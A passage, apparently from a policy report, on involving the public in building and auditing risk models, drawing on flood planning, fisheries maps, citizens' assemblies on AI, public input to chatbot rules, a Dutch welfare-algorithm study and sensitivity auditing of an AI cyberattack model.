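Specialists often take over at this stage. Landström and colleagues describe a river-planning project in Portugal that held three workshops over nine months. The first drew 57 representatives of interested groups, who helped define the problem. Only 17 attended the second, where a simulation with 91 variables took shape. The researchers then wrote the equations, set the values and ran the sensitivity analysis themselves. People who leave after the first workshop therefore have very little say in how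 the model works.

### Testing the model and deciding what to do

Local people can sometimes test a model better than its builders can. The modellers in Ryedale briefly doubted their model's assumptions about the size of the 2007 flood because some older reports by consultants seemed to contradict them. They took the problem to the group, where local members knew that a farmer had altered the stretch of river that the flow estimates came from. Landström and colleagues report that this information settled the modellers' doubts about the estimates.

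In October 2008, about 200 people came to see the model at Pickering Town Hall. The modellers had not yet validated it in the usual scientific way, so visitors who trusted it were partly trusting the people who had built it.

Participants usually have the least control over the final decision, because others hold the legal authority and the money. According to *Work Packages*, the project's own account, the regional Environment Agency took up the group's strategy, and the environment ministry funded it as a demonstration project. The group had influence, but the agency could have ignored its strategy.

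In *Doing flood risk science differently*, Lane, Odoni and colleagues (2011) present the project as an experiment in changing the position of scientists. They write that its purpose became as much to create a public able to intervene in a political deadlock as to find a solution.

The group estimated that its research cost less than £110,000. Local newspapers had reported that more than £750,000 was spent exploring options for Pickering in earlier years. The comparison is encouraging but not quite fair, because the group could draw on the earlier studies and did not have to design a finished scheme. There was also no comparison town, and the agency might have changed course without the group's work, because Pickering had just flooded and its residents were angry.

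Some supporters of AI risk modelling cite California's Rigs-to-Reefs project as an example of a model that ended a political fight. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen, marine biologists, shipping interests and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades over what to do with huge oil platforms off the Santa Barbara coast. By the supporters' account, a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations then agreed on the same plan. California's legislature passed the plan almost unanimously as Assembly Bill 2503.

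The people who tell this story say they saw it first-hand, but they were promoting the same approach for AI and cite no independent evaluation. The law is good evidence that a compromise existed, but not that the model produced it. The law let companies leave part of a platform in the sea if they handed over a share of the money they saved, and that offer could have attracted support without any model.

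Even if the modelling led to the agreement, the support of 20 out of 22 organisations doesn't mean that 91% of the people affected agreed. One organisation may have thousands of members and another a handful of staff, and the two that disagreed may have had the most to lose. An independent evaluator could ask all 22 what they believed before and after the modelling, and what changed their minds. Without that evidence, the case shows only that modelling and agreement can occur together, not that modelling causes agreement.

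### How closely merged maps match experts' maps

The best-known tests of merged maps come from fisheries. Aminpour Mohammadabadi (2020) reports two, both done with colleagues, in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems*.

The larger test concerned pike in north-western Germany. The maps came from 135 anglers, 52 angling club managers and 31 fisheries managers. Participants received a list of factors, such as spawning grounds, angling pressure and cormorants, and could add their own. Seventeen fishery scientists also drew maps, which the team merged into a reference model.

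About 70% of the strong arrows in either the merged stakeholder map or the scientists' map appeared in both. The same measure of overlap with the scientists' map was between 53% and 63% for the three groups' separate maps, and about 30% for randomly generated maps. The merged map also behaved most like the scientists' map across 10,000 simulated changes, such as more angling or less prey. On this evidence, people without scientific careers can together produce a detailed picture of a complicated system that is close to the experts'.

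The result depended heavily on the merging method. On a scale where 1 means no error compared with the scientists' map, a simple average of all 218 maps scored 0.36. Averaging within each of the three groups and then taking the median of those averages scored 0.65. With the simple average, large samples did worse than moderate ones. The researchers suspect that people in the same group influence each other, so adding more of them strengthens their shared mistakes.

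The better method also changes how much each person counts. Each group supplies one average whatever its size, so 31 fisheries managers together have as much weight as 135 anglers. A modeller who wants agreement with scientists would choose this method, but someone who thinks every affected person should count equally has a reason to object, and that objection has no technical answer.

The test has other weaknesses. Arlinghaus, Gray and colleagues collected the anglers' maps in 2010 for a different study (*A long road to shared understanding*). They compared five merging methods on these same maps, so the best one might do less well on new maps. German anglers also have to take a 30-hour course to get a licence, so most of the participants had probably learned some of the same ecology as the scientists.

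The second test, on striped bass in Massachusetts, was much smaller. Thirteen recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 fisheries managers drew maps online. Eight fisheries experts then rated the merged map and each group's map without knowing which was which.

| Map | Experts' average rating for structure |
|---|---|
| All three groups merged | 65% |
| Fisheries managers | 55% |
| Recreational fishers | 48% |
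| Commercial fishers | 43% |

These percentages are scores on a seven-point scale, so 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the arrows were correct. Hiding the maps' origins kept the experts from favouring a group by name. But the team recruited some of the experts from agencies it had also approached to find managers. The managers' map may have scored higher than the fishers' maps partly because the experts and managers had a similar outlook.

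Both tests also use scientists as the standard, so knowledge that a commercial fisher has and the scientists lack lowers the score. Aminpour Mohammadabadi acknowledges that the scientists' pike map may not be the best. A fairer test would compare both maps with what later happened to the fish. The existing results are still useful to anyone who fears that the public would produce nonsense, but they can't show that public participation improves on the experts.

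### What groups learn from building a model together

In group model building, participants work together from the start. The method comes from system dynamics, which represents a problem as quantities that build up or drain away, the flows between them and the feedback loops that connect them. A facilitator asks the group what is happening and why, and a modeller turns the answers into a diagram and often a simulation. The participants are usually the client, such as a company's managers, rather than the people the decision will affect.

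*Group Model Building*, an early version of a review by Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, collected 81 cases and recorded whether participants learned something, agreed more, or changed what their organisation did. The final version, *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), covers 107 cases. About 88% had positive results, but the cases are hard to compare because assessment and reporting varied so much.

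That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the cases described a single project, often with no measurements. Rouwette and colleagues also suspected that people seldom publish failures. If half of all projects succeed, and teams write up 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, then 90% of the published cases will be successes. Akkermans and Vennix (1997) had already complained that most of the evidence was anecdotes and consultants' assurances.

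Studies with a control group gave weaker results. Rouwette and colleagues describe one in which people who took part in a computer simulation understood the problem better afterwards, but so did a control group taught in a traditional way. In another experiment, participants who had used a simulation still had far simpler ideas about an economic system than the experts did.

People in both studies used a finished model and did not help build one, so the studies are weak evidence against group model building. They are more relevant to Meyer's hope that a well-designed interface will make expert reasoning accessible to outsiders. Letting people move sliders on a risk graph may teach them no more than a good lecture would.

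The evidence has improved since then. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, found at least 45 studies with quantitative results, some of them controlled experiments. They found some evidence that group model building supports communication and agreement better than ordinary facilitation. Nobody had compared it with other structured ways of working through a problem, and Scott and colleagues wanted more objective measures to supplement the surveys.

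Greater agreement isn't always good for democracy. A group can agree because its members understand each other better, or because the confident ones have worn down the rest, and it is hard to tell which from a survey at the end of a workshop. The Ryedale researchers were wise to aim for a shared understanding of the problem rather than promise a consensus. A majority of the group came to support upstream storage.

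### Alternating analysis with deliberation

In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, recommended involving the public in risk assessments from the beginning. Agencies had tended to let scientists finish an assessment and then explain it to everyone else. The committee's report, *Understanding Risk*, proposed going back and forth between analysis and public deliberation, so that deliberation helps decide what to analyse and the analysis informs further deliberation.

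The hospital could start by asking patients and staff which harms worry them. If patients mention long waits as well as deaths, the modellers would add waiting times to the network. They might then report that most of the estimated harm comes from advice that nobody checks. In response, patients and staff might ask for a new option, such as a limit on how many patients the system may sort when the ward is short of nurses, and the modellers would estimate its effects.

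The committee didn't want lengthy public discussions of every minor decision, and it left the final decision with the responsible agency. An agency can therefore follow the procedure, listen to the participants and then do what it had already planned. The agency also decides when to end the discussion. A written rule requiring the agency to explain any departure from the participants' advice would help, though it would not give them a veto.

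Sensitivity analysis makes it more practical to build models with affected people, because it shows which questions are worth their time. If changing an arrow's strength moves the estimated risk from 5% to 5.1%, modellers can probably settle it themselves, but they should take a choice back to the people affected when it changes which policy looks best, as counting missing arrows as zero might.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a different order for AI, in which experts first draw a causal graph of how the technology might develop and identify early warning signs, and the public then debates what to do about them. Public attention is limited, so it makes sense to direct it at developments that people can still influence. But the experts would already have chosen what to watch for before the debate began. Cremer and Whittlestone themselves distinguish real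 participation from consultations that only help to legitimise a technology someone has already settled on. Asking people which outcomes they fear before the experts draw the graph would reduce the risk of such a consultation with little extra effort.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems that differ from AI catastrophe in important ways.

| Condition | Flooding in Pickering | AI that sorts hospital patients | Loss of control over advanced AI |
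|---|---|---|---|
| Participants know the system at first hand | Yes | They know the ward but not the software | No |
| Organisers can find the people affected | Yes | Mostly | Only by sampling the whole world |
| Events can soon expose mistakes in the model | Yes, at the next flood | Yes, within months | Only for the early steps |
| A known body can act on the results | The Environment Agency | The hospital | A few companies and governments, which may disagree |

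For AI in a particular workplace or public service, most of the conditions hold. Call-centre workers know how often their colleagues override an AI system's suggestions, and benefit claimants know what happens when a letter goes to the wrong address. Modellers who leave these people out will probably get some of the causal arrows in their models wrong.

Independence may be harder to arrange. People in Pickering blamed the Environment Agency for failing to protect the town, and they would work with the researchers only after learning that the project had no formal link to the agency. The researchers had a public grant and were free to abandon the model they had brought. A team that an AI company pays to model the risks of its own product might find it difficult to be that independent or to abandon its model.

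Speed is another problem. The Ryedale group took a year, and rivers change slowly, but an AI developer could release several new systems in that time. A group modelling AI risk would therefore have to reconvene often or concentrate on the parts of the graph that change least, such as which harms matter and how institutions respond to accidents.

The argument from local knowledge largely fails for a risk like AI takeover. Neither the public nor the experts have seen a superhuman system try to gain power, so neither can report on it first-hand, as residents can report an altered riverbank. The experts know far more about how current systems work, which is a good reason to let them draw the technical arrows in the model's graph. But other parts of the graph describe how voters, workers, soldiers and officials would react to a crisis, and people in those groups could at least tell the experts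 when a guess about their behaviour looks wrong.

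## Public participation in AI risk assessment so far

Companies, universities and civic groups have asked tens of thousands of people what they fear or want from AI. They have rarely let those people change a risk analysis and almost never let them make the decision that follows.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale called the Democracy Levels for comparing such exercises by how much power an authority, such as an AI company or regulator, has handed to a democratic process. The idea comes partly from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

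| Level | Who decides | Example: how much risk a company may take when it releases an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority alone | The company sets the limit |
| L1 | The authority, after hearing from the public | A panel suggests a limit, and the company does what it likes with the suggestion |
| L2 | The public process, unless the authority amends or vetoes the result under rules fixed beforehand | The panel's limit applies unless the company shows that it meets a published ground for rejection |
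| L3 | The public process, with no veto | The panel's limit applies if it is feasible |
| L4 | As L3, and the process starts automatically | A new panel meets whenever a system reaches a certain capability |
| L5 | Democratic bodies, which also decide when and how to hold such processes | The public controls the rules for calling panels |

The levels measure only how much power participants have. Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of the process separately, asking whether participants are representative, well informed and able to deliberate, because a binding decision from a bad process could be worse than bad advice.

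### Answering a survey

Anthropic (2026) commissioned an online survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 for a project called the Anthropic Public Record. Respondents rated how much each of 20 possible harms from a list worried them. Of these respondents, 64% were worried about job loss, 56% about becoming unable to think without AI, and 52% about misinformation. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

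This survey, like Pew's, measured attitudes, so a modeller couldn't use the 64% as a probability in a risk graph. The company also wrote the list of harms, so the ranking can't include any that the company overlooked.

Anthropic says that companies alone should not set the direction of AI, and that measuring the public's hopes and fears helps companies address them. It mentions some of its own policy proposals that relate to the survey's findings but does not say that the survey changed them, so the survey is L1 at most.

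Open questions give people more freedom in how they answer. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents read a story about a tenant and a landlord who both ask an AI for legal advice, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI mediates without a human judge. They then described the risks and benefits in their own words.

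For legal advice alone, the researchers sorted the answers into 17 kinds of risk and 8 kinds of benefit. The most common risks were errors by the AI, gaps in its knowledge of the law and the lack of a human element. A few people raised less obvious problems, such as that users might get misleading advice by telling the AI only their side of the story, or that courts might face more lawsuits because AI makes complaints so easy to write. Fewer than 5% of answers mentioned either, so a list of the public's top concerns would omit them. Such rare answers may still be more useful to a modeller than common ones if they identify causes missing from the model.

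People who could list many risks did not necessarily reject the technology. On average, respondents slightly agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, with a score of about 3.3 out of 5 for both uses. Some accepted AI for a simple rent dispute but not for complicated cases, and some thought an AI should never replace a judge.

European law doesn't require companies to consult the public, and the EU's Code of Practice only calls for them to take account of affected stakeholders. Kieslich and colleagues argue that experts often miss what affected people experience, and that experts' own values shape how they weigh risks against benefits. Their survey is good evidence that ordinary people can name relevant risks, but weaker evidence that experts would have missed them, because the researchers compared the answers with earlier studies of legal professionals instead of asking experts the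 same questions. Participants gained no power over decisions, since no authority had agreed to use their answers, and the researchers report no decision that changed as a result.

### Advising on priorities

Citizens' assemblies give people time to learn and argue before they give their views. Organisers usually choose the members by lot and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in French-speaking Switzerland.

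The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who completed a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend, equal to 2.5% of the addresses contacted. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers by weighted lottery. Volunteers were more likely than respondents overall to have a degree (49% against 44%) and less likely to be firmly on the political right (7% against 11%). The weighting partly corrected this, though only 37.5% of the final group had degrees.

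Members heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues themselves and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, labels for human-made work, and an independent body to audit AI ethics. Loss of control was not among the five issues, although 63% of questionnaire respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In its opening message, the assembly did call for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves.

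The organisers describe the proposals as a basis for further debate. They name no public body that had promised to adopt or even respond to them, so the assembly was also L1 at most.

In Ireland, a platform for patient organisations, science and industry brought together 24 people between September and December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. They called for strong legislation and regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee then recommended a citizens' assembly on AI as one of 85 recommendations. The committee repeated the request in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

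In Scotland, 99 people attended a one-day "stakeholder assembly" in spring 2026 and produced recommendations for the Scottish and UK governments. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a citizens' assembly as a way to build on this work.

Meta, which owns Facebook, holds Community Forums on AI whose members are meant to represent the wider public. In a paper, Ovadya and colleagues rate the forums L1 because members' views inform Meta's policies and products but don't bind the company. Two of the paper's 14 authors work at Meta, though the rating is not especially favorable to the company.

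None of these panels reviewed a formal AI risk model, but one proposed design comes closer. A report by the campaign group Connected by Data, summarised by the Living Library, sets out five designs for citizens' assemblies on AI. In one of them, citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports. Such a panel could question the choices behind a risk estimate before ministers used it.

### Writing rules for a chatbot

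In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that runs public input exercises, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose the rules for a "constitution", a list of written principles of the kind Anthropic partly uses to train its chatbots. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that the sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, to vote on existing rules or add their own, and text they contributed went into an AI system.

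The researchers then trained a chatbot on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), their paper on the method, presents it as a response to evidence that language models tend to reflect the values of a limited part of society. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic removed duplicate rules, slightly changed others and used the list for a research system. The company later used one clause to help train a system it released.

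Ovadya and colleagues describe this as arguably a move from L0 to L1. It would have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, change and reject rules, and L3 if it had also promised to adopt the outcome. These commitments could have given the same 1,000 people much more power without changing what they were asked to do.

CIP called the exercise an "Alignment Assembly", a way for the public to steer how an AI behaves. It was not a risk assessment, since nobody estimated how likely or severe any harm was. It still shows that the public can supply content as well as opinions, and that whoever edits the content keeps considerable control.

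A project in Montréal had the same editing problem on a larger scale. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations on a dataset for training AI to draw inclusive public spaces. The communities defined 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria. When residents compared images from the trained and original systems, they preferred the trained system in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. Mushkani treats this neutrality as information for the people governing the system, not as noise to remove. A risk modeller who reduces hundreds of public concerns to a few variables should likewise record which concerns were merged and what stayed in dispute.

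### Adding hazards to a map of a welfare system

The closest thing to public participation in building an AI risk model comes from a Dutch city. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. The city's public register of algorithms states that a caseworker makes the final decision and that the city has assessed the tool's effects on privacy and fundamental rights.

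Eight people took part in the study: four municipal staff, two members of the municipal ombudsman's staff, and one person from each of two civil society organisations. Six of them, two from each group, annotated a map of the system. The municipal staff worked in one three-hour workshop and the others in a second.

The researchers had drawn a first map, mostly from the register, and printed it on large sheets of paper. Participants spent 40 minutes alone with the map and a worksheet of 11 questions, then another 40 minutes comparing ideas and adding to it. The researchers merged the six maps and used the result in a System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. It has four steps:

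1. Decide which losses to prevent.
2. Map who controls what, and what information comes back to them.
3. Find actions that would be unsafe in bad conditions.
4. Describe how those actions could lead to a loss.

Participants worked only on the second step. Municipal staff added the city's politicians, who commission both Avola and the register. Civil society staff added ways to complain outside the municipality, including the data protection authority and the courts. They also asked who had carried out the impact assessments and whether these still applied to the current version of Avola. From these additions and their own reading, the researchers identified three main hazards that the register did not show.

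| Hazard | What participants contributed | What the researchers found or added |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant wrongly loses benefits because a caseworker accepts a mistaken recommendation | A warning about out-of-date personal data, and doubts about the conditions in which caseworkers decide | Evidence from other research that people rely too much on automated advice |
| Avola's performance deteriorates because nobody notices repeated errors | Questions about how complaints are handled and what incident reports contain | The city did not track Avola's error rate |
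| A claimant or ombudsman cannot contest a wrong decision | The observation that the register says assessments exist but not what they found | The rights assessment did not describe the legal tests of the software |

These failures are possible but unproven, and the researchers found no evidence in the rights assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But the assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, and an outsider could not have found this statement in the register.

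The study gives good reason to let outsiders question a system map, but it can't show how much the mapping contributed. Some of the most useful evidence came from internal documents that the city shared with the researchers. Another team with the same documents but no workshops might have found some of the same hazards.

Ombudsman staff added the least to the map, partly because the format did not suit them. One observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. Another said that their work starts with how a person is affected, not with how a system operates. Judging participation by the number of boxes and arrows people added would have undervalued both remarks.

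No benefit claimants took part. The researchers chose groups that knew about algorithm governance and its effects on citizens, and they argue that people who suffer harm often need such experts to make their case. Consulting these groups is a reasonable way to learn how complaints move through a bureaucracy, but a much weaker basis for deciding which losses matter. Claimants might have added, for example, going weeks without rent money while a correct decision was pending, which none of the three hazards covers. No caseworkers took part either, although the first hazard depends on how they act under pressure.

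People can have a large influence on a risk model without influencing the decision it informs. In this study, the participants changed the analysis, but de Troya and colleagues report no change to Avola or the register. The city cooperated but did not commit to acting on the findings, so the study rates at most L1 on the Democracy Levels, no higher than a survey.

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms. Ovadya and colleagues rate these decisions L4, but they rate the board's broader policy advice only L1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and the board's rulings are not assessments of AI risk. None of the exercises on AI described here went beyond L1.

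### Simulated stakeholders

Recruiting affected people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried simulating them. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, describe a tool in which language models play people with a stake in an AI system. They tested it on companion chatbots.

The tool starts with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator. Each simulated person suggests others who influence the chatbot or are affected by it, and the software removes duplicates. It then connects the roles in a network, and each proposes risks after reading those its neighbours proposed. The researchers got the best results from a "small-world" network, which has close-knit clusters and a few links between them.

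Finally, the tool ranks the risks by the position of whoever raised them. One ranking favours roles with many connections, which tend to raise familiar problems. Another favours roles that link otherwise separate groups. A simulated parent, for instance, warned that a child might rely on the chatbot and fail to develop real friendships. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of ranking is a value judgement.

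In the first test, the team compared the software's ideas with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops. Ranking by links between groups raised the average novelty score by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale, compared with asking a single language model. However, the team scored only risks that matched something on the practitioners' list, so the test ignored any that the practitioners had missed, which are the kind the software is supposed to find. The team also found no match among the software's ideas for 56% of the practitioners' risks.

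The second test is more persuasive. Forty young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams to trace the consequences of companion chatbots. The six teams that started from the software's risks listed an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the five that started from practitioners' risks. Both groups found the same number of immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later, indirect ones. The sample is small and a longer list isn't always better, but the result suggests that simulated stakeholders can help people anticipate more indirect consequences.

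Zhou and colleagues warn that the tool's output "must not be submitted to auditors or regulators" as a substitute for real stakeholders' evidence. Simulated people lack lived experience and the authority to speak for a community, and may turn marginalised groups into caricatures. The tool is better used to find out whom to invite. If a simulated mental health advocate raises serious risks that nobody else does, the organisers have a reason to recruit a real advocate.

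The warning matters because a company under pressure could run a thousand simulated stakeholders in an afternoon and call the result public input.

### Influence, sponsors and organised groups

Critics of public consultation often complain that an organisation can take credit for listening while keeping every decision to itself. Ovadya and colleagues reply that early, imperfect exercises build the skills for more ambitious ones, and that handing over too much power at once can backfire. They also want their "democracy levels" framework to expose organisations that claim to be more democratic than they are.

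That defence is fair for a first attempt but becomes less convincing if the public's power never grows. In 2023 Anthropic let about 1,000 people propose rules for a chatbot. Its 2025 survey reached about 50 times as many people, including many who don't use AI, but asked them to rate harms the company had listed. The larger exercise gave people no more power, though the two had different purposes, so this isn't simply a step backwards. Moving to L2 need not take much effort, since an organisation mainly has to publish its grounds for rejecting proposals before it sees them.

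Another criticism is that sponsors can influence the result by choosing the question, the participants and the experts. The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly, helped pay for it and supplied the professor who introduced members to AI. Among other proposals, members called for long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. They also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end of the assembly than at the start.

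Support for universities may have predated the assembly, as 57% of the people who answered the questionnaire trusted them to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The organisers can also point to several safeguards. The Federal Statistical Office supplied the addresses, a separate association designed and ran the discussions, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But members can't easily judge what a speaker left out. The organisers could have surveyed unselected volunteers before and after the assembly. If those volunteers' views of AI had not changed, the assembly would be the likely cause of the shift in members' views, though it would still be unclear whether members had learned more or heard a one-sided account.

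Some people would prefer governments to run these exercises instead of companies. Ovadya and colleagues want democratic processes in both. They argue that companies know more about their systems and can act faster, that AI crosses borders, and that some governments are undemocratic themselves. Low public trust is a problem for both. In Anthropic's survey, 20% of Americans trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, only slightly more than trusted AI companies, while 43% trusted independent experts. A university may therefore be a more credible host for a panel, but it can't make a company or a legislature act on the results.

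Some political scientists object to panels of randomly chosen individuals because unions, patient groups and political parties have members, bargaining experience and the ability to keep up pressure for years, whereas a panel usually disbands after a few weekends. The Swiss assembly proposed that unions and umbrella organisations spend some of their funds on retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. But none of the speakers named in its final report represented a union, and the assembly's members could not negotiate with one.

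Supporters reply that panels can complement existing institutions, and that a lottery reaches people whom no organisation represents. The Dutch study shows the need for this, since it included organisations that defend citizens but no claimants. The Swiss assembly had individual citizens but gave organised groups no formal role. Future exercises could use both. Organised groups could propose hazards and question the experts, a randomly chosen panel could decide which hazards matter most, and the groups could then press the authority to respond.

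Negotiating with organised groups can take a long time, however. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how American doctors, patients and donors' families argued for about a decade over an algorithm for allocating kidneys to transplant patients before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept. A year-long process like the Ryedale flood project, and even more so a decade-long one, suits only questions that outlast any one AI system, such as which harms nobody should be allowed to risk.

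## Disclosing and checking the choices inside a model

Small teams will build most AI risk models in a few months, for officials with deadlines, and everyone else will first see the models when they are finished. Outsiders can then challenge a team's choices only if the team has published them. Most outsiders will also need someone with the time and skill to check the model for them.

### What a useful disclosure contains

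A modelling team could fit the essentials on a few pages:

- The harms and variables it left out, with a reason for each.
- The source of every estimate, whether a set of records, a panel of experts, a language model or one person's guess.
- Who paid for the work, and whether they would gain from a high or a low result.
- The structures it considered and rejected, such as a graph with a second path to catastrophe.
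- The result under assumptions that a reasonable critic would choose.

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI already covers much of this, but people who quote only the 5% estimate leave all of it out. A team should therefore print its disclosure next to the number, not in an appendix.

Results under rival assumptions take the most work to produce, but they are often the most useful. In an invented example, a rule requires a pause in AI development when the estimated risk reaches 10%.

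| Version of the model | Estimated risk | Does the rule require a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| As published: median of the experts, takeover only | 6% | No |
| Mean of the experts instead of the median | 12% | Yes |
| An independent second path added, with a 5% chance | 10.7% | Yes |
| Both changes | 16.4% | Yes |

Officials who saw only the first row would think the risk was well below the limit. With all four rows, they would know that the answer depends on two choices the team made and could ask the team to defend those choices.

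The team should keep these records as it builds the model, because modellers can't disclose choices they have forgotten. Building a model can take a long time, and Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) warn in *Sensitivity auditing* that modellers may forget their own assumptions.

### The rules of sensitivity auditing

Sensitivity auditing extends sensitivity analysis from a model's inputs and structure to the whole process, including who built the model and for what purpose. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, set out the method, and compare some uses of modelling to the Latin that elites once used to confuse everybody else. They give seven rules:

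1. Check whether the mathematics explains the issue or merely impresses people.
2. Hunt for assumptions, especially unstated ones.
3. Check whether the modellers have played down the uncertainty in their inputs, or exaggerated it.
4. Find the assumptions that matter most before critics do.
5. Make the model open enough for outsiders to follow.
6. Do the right sums, which means asking whether the model answers the question people care about and who would lose from the answer.
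7. Vary all the uncertain inputs together.

Changing inputs one at a time can badly understate the uncertainty. In the earlier cyberattack example, the expected damage without AI was $30 million a year. Raising only the number of groups from 100 to 150 gives $45 million, only the attempts from five to eight gives $48 million, and only the success rate from 2% to 3% gives $45 million. Raising all three gives $108 million. A team that tested each input separately would report a worst case of $48 million, less than half the damage when all three rise together.

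A Dutch study of power lines shows what a search for assumptions can find. In 2000 the country's Health Council found a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead lines. The ministry asked the national public health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the association were causal. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with a national total of about 110.

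Other researchers later identified 35 assumptions behind that figure, and a workshop of experts, including some from the institute, ranked them by their likely effect on the result. The assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all ranked first. The most influential assumptions also had the weakest support. The most troublesome ones were already built into figures the institute took from other fields. An auditor of an AI risk graph should therefore also ask how testers produced the numbers they supplied, for instance whether they counted doubtful transcripts as deception.

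Saltelli and colleagues also recommend grading each number's "pedigree", or how it was produced, on five-point scales. One scale runs from crude speculation to a large sample of direct measurements. Two arrows in a risk graph might both have a probability of 40%, one based on thousands of recorded attacks and the other on one philosopher's judgement about events in 2070. A grade beside each number would help readers see this difference in evidence.

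The method is supposed to open the review to an "extended peer community" of anyone who wants to take part. The power-line workshop fell short, since its participants were experts, and Saltelli and colleagues mention no families who lived near the lines.

In June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues published a manifesto in the journal *Nature*, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*. It asks modellers to mind their assumptions, their hubris, their framing, the consequences of producing numbers, and what they don't know. Its example of hubris is a model of the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The model had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, and regulators wanted it to predict the site's safety over a million years. But the time water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of 1,000, so the other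 detail was of little use.

The manifesto also criticises false precision. British modellers predicted 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 if the government did nothing, although their own analysis gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000 when they varied only one parameter. Some questions have no numerical answer, as the American epidemiologist Anthony Fauci once told a politician.

Saltelli and colleagues call for "full and frank disclosure" but rely mainly on social norms to bring it about, which is the manifesto's main weakness. They acknowledge that infectious disease modellers already had similar guidelines and had not widely adopted them. A regulator could secure more disclosure by refusing to consider models submitted without it.

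### A trial audit of a cyberattack model

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI discuss many of the choices in their method for estimating AI-enabled cyberattacks, which makes the method a good one to audit. Here are the seven rules applied to it.

| Rule | What the team offers | What an auditor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Does the maths explain or impress? | Predictions that events could contradict, such as a tenfold rise in damage | How could anyone check a claim of 90% confidence about a rare disaster? |
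| Hunt for assumptions | An open discussion of many of them | Who decided which of the 560 attack combinations were implausible? |
| Uncertain inputs | A range for every estimate | Do the ranges cover what the experts don't know? |
| Assumptions that matter most | A test that swapped one measure of AI ability for another | How does the total change if it relies on the human experts who disagreed with the simulated ones? |
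| Openness | The method in one paper and the full cyber models in another | Can an outsider rerun the simulation? |
| The right sums | Damage in US dollars | Who suffers without losing much money? |
| Vary everything together | A simulation that varies all the estimates at once | What if the scenarios and the unit of harm change too? |

The method does fairly well on assumptions, and its simulation varies the estimates together, as the last rule requires. It does worst on the rule about doing the right sums. A dollar total suits an insurer quite well, but a legislature also needs to know how many people would lose medical care or have private photographs published. The team could report those numbers alongside the dollar totals for the same scenarios.

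An auditor should also ask how much confidence the results deserve. The team acknowledges that a confident conclusion usually requires very high confidence in every step, but believes that its simulation still allows one. The simulation can combine only the doubts that experts expressed, so it can't account for doubt about a kind of attack that nobody put in the model.

Murray and colleagues compare risk thresholds for AI with one from aviation. The US regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Aviation engineers can test parts thousands of times and compare their predictions with long accident records. The team points out that there is little data on harm directly traceable to AI. A threshold for AI can therefore look as exact as the aviation one but rest on much weaker evidence.

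Few people outside the team could carry out an audit like this in full. According to its summary, *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* starts from the problem that users can usually judge only whether a model seems plausible and trustworthy, while its builders can test it in many ways.

### Can a graph let outsiders in?

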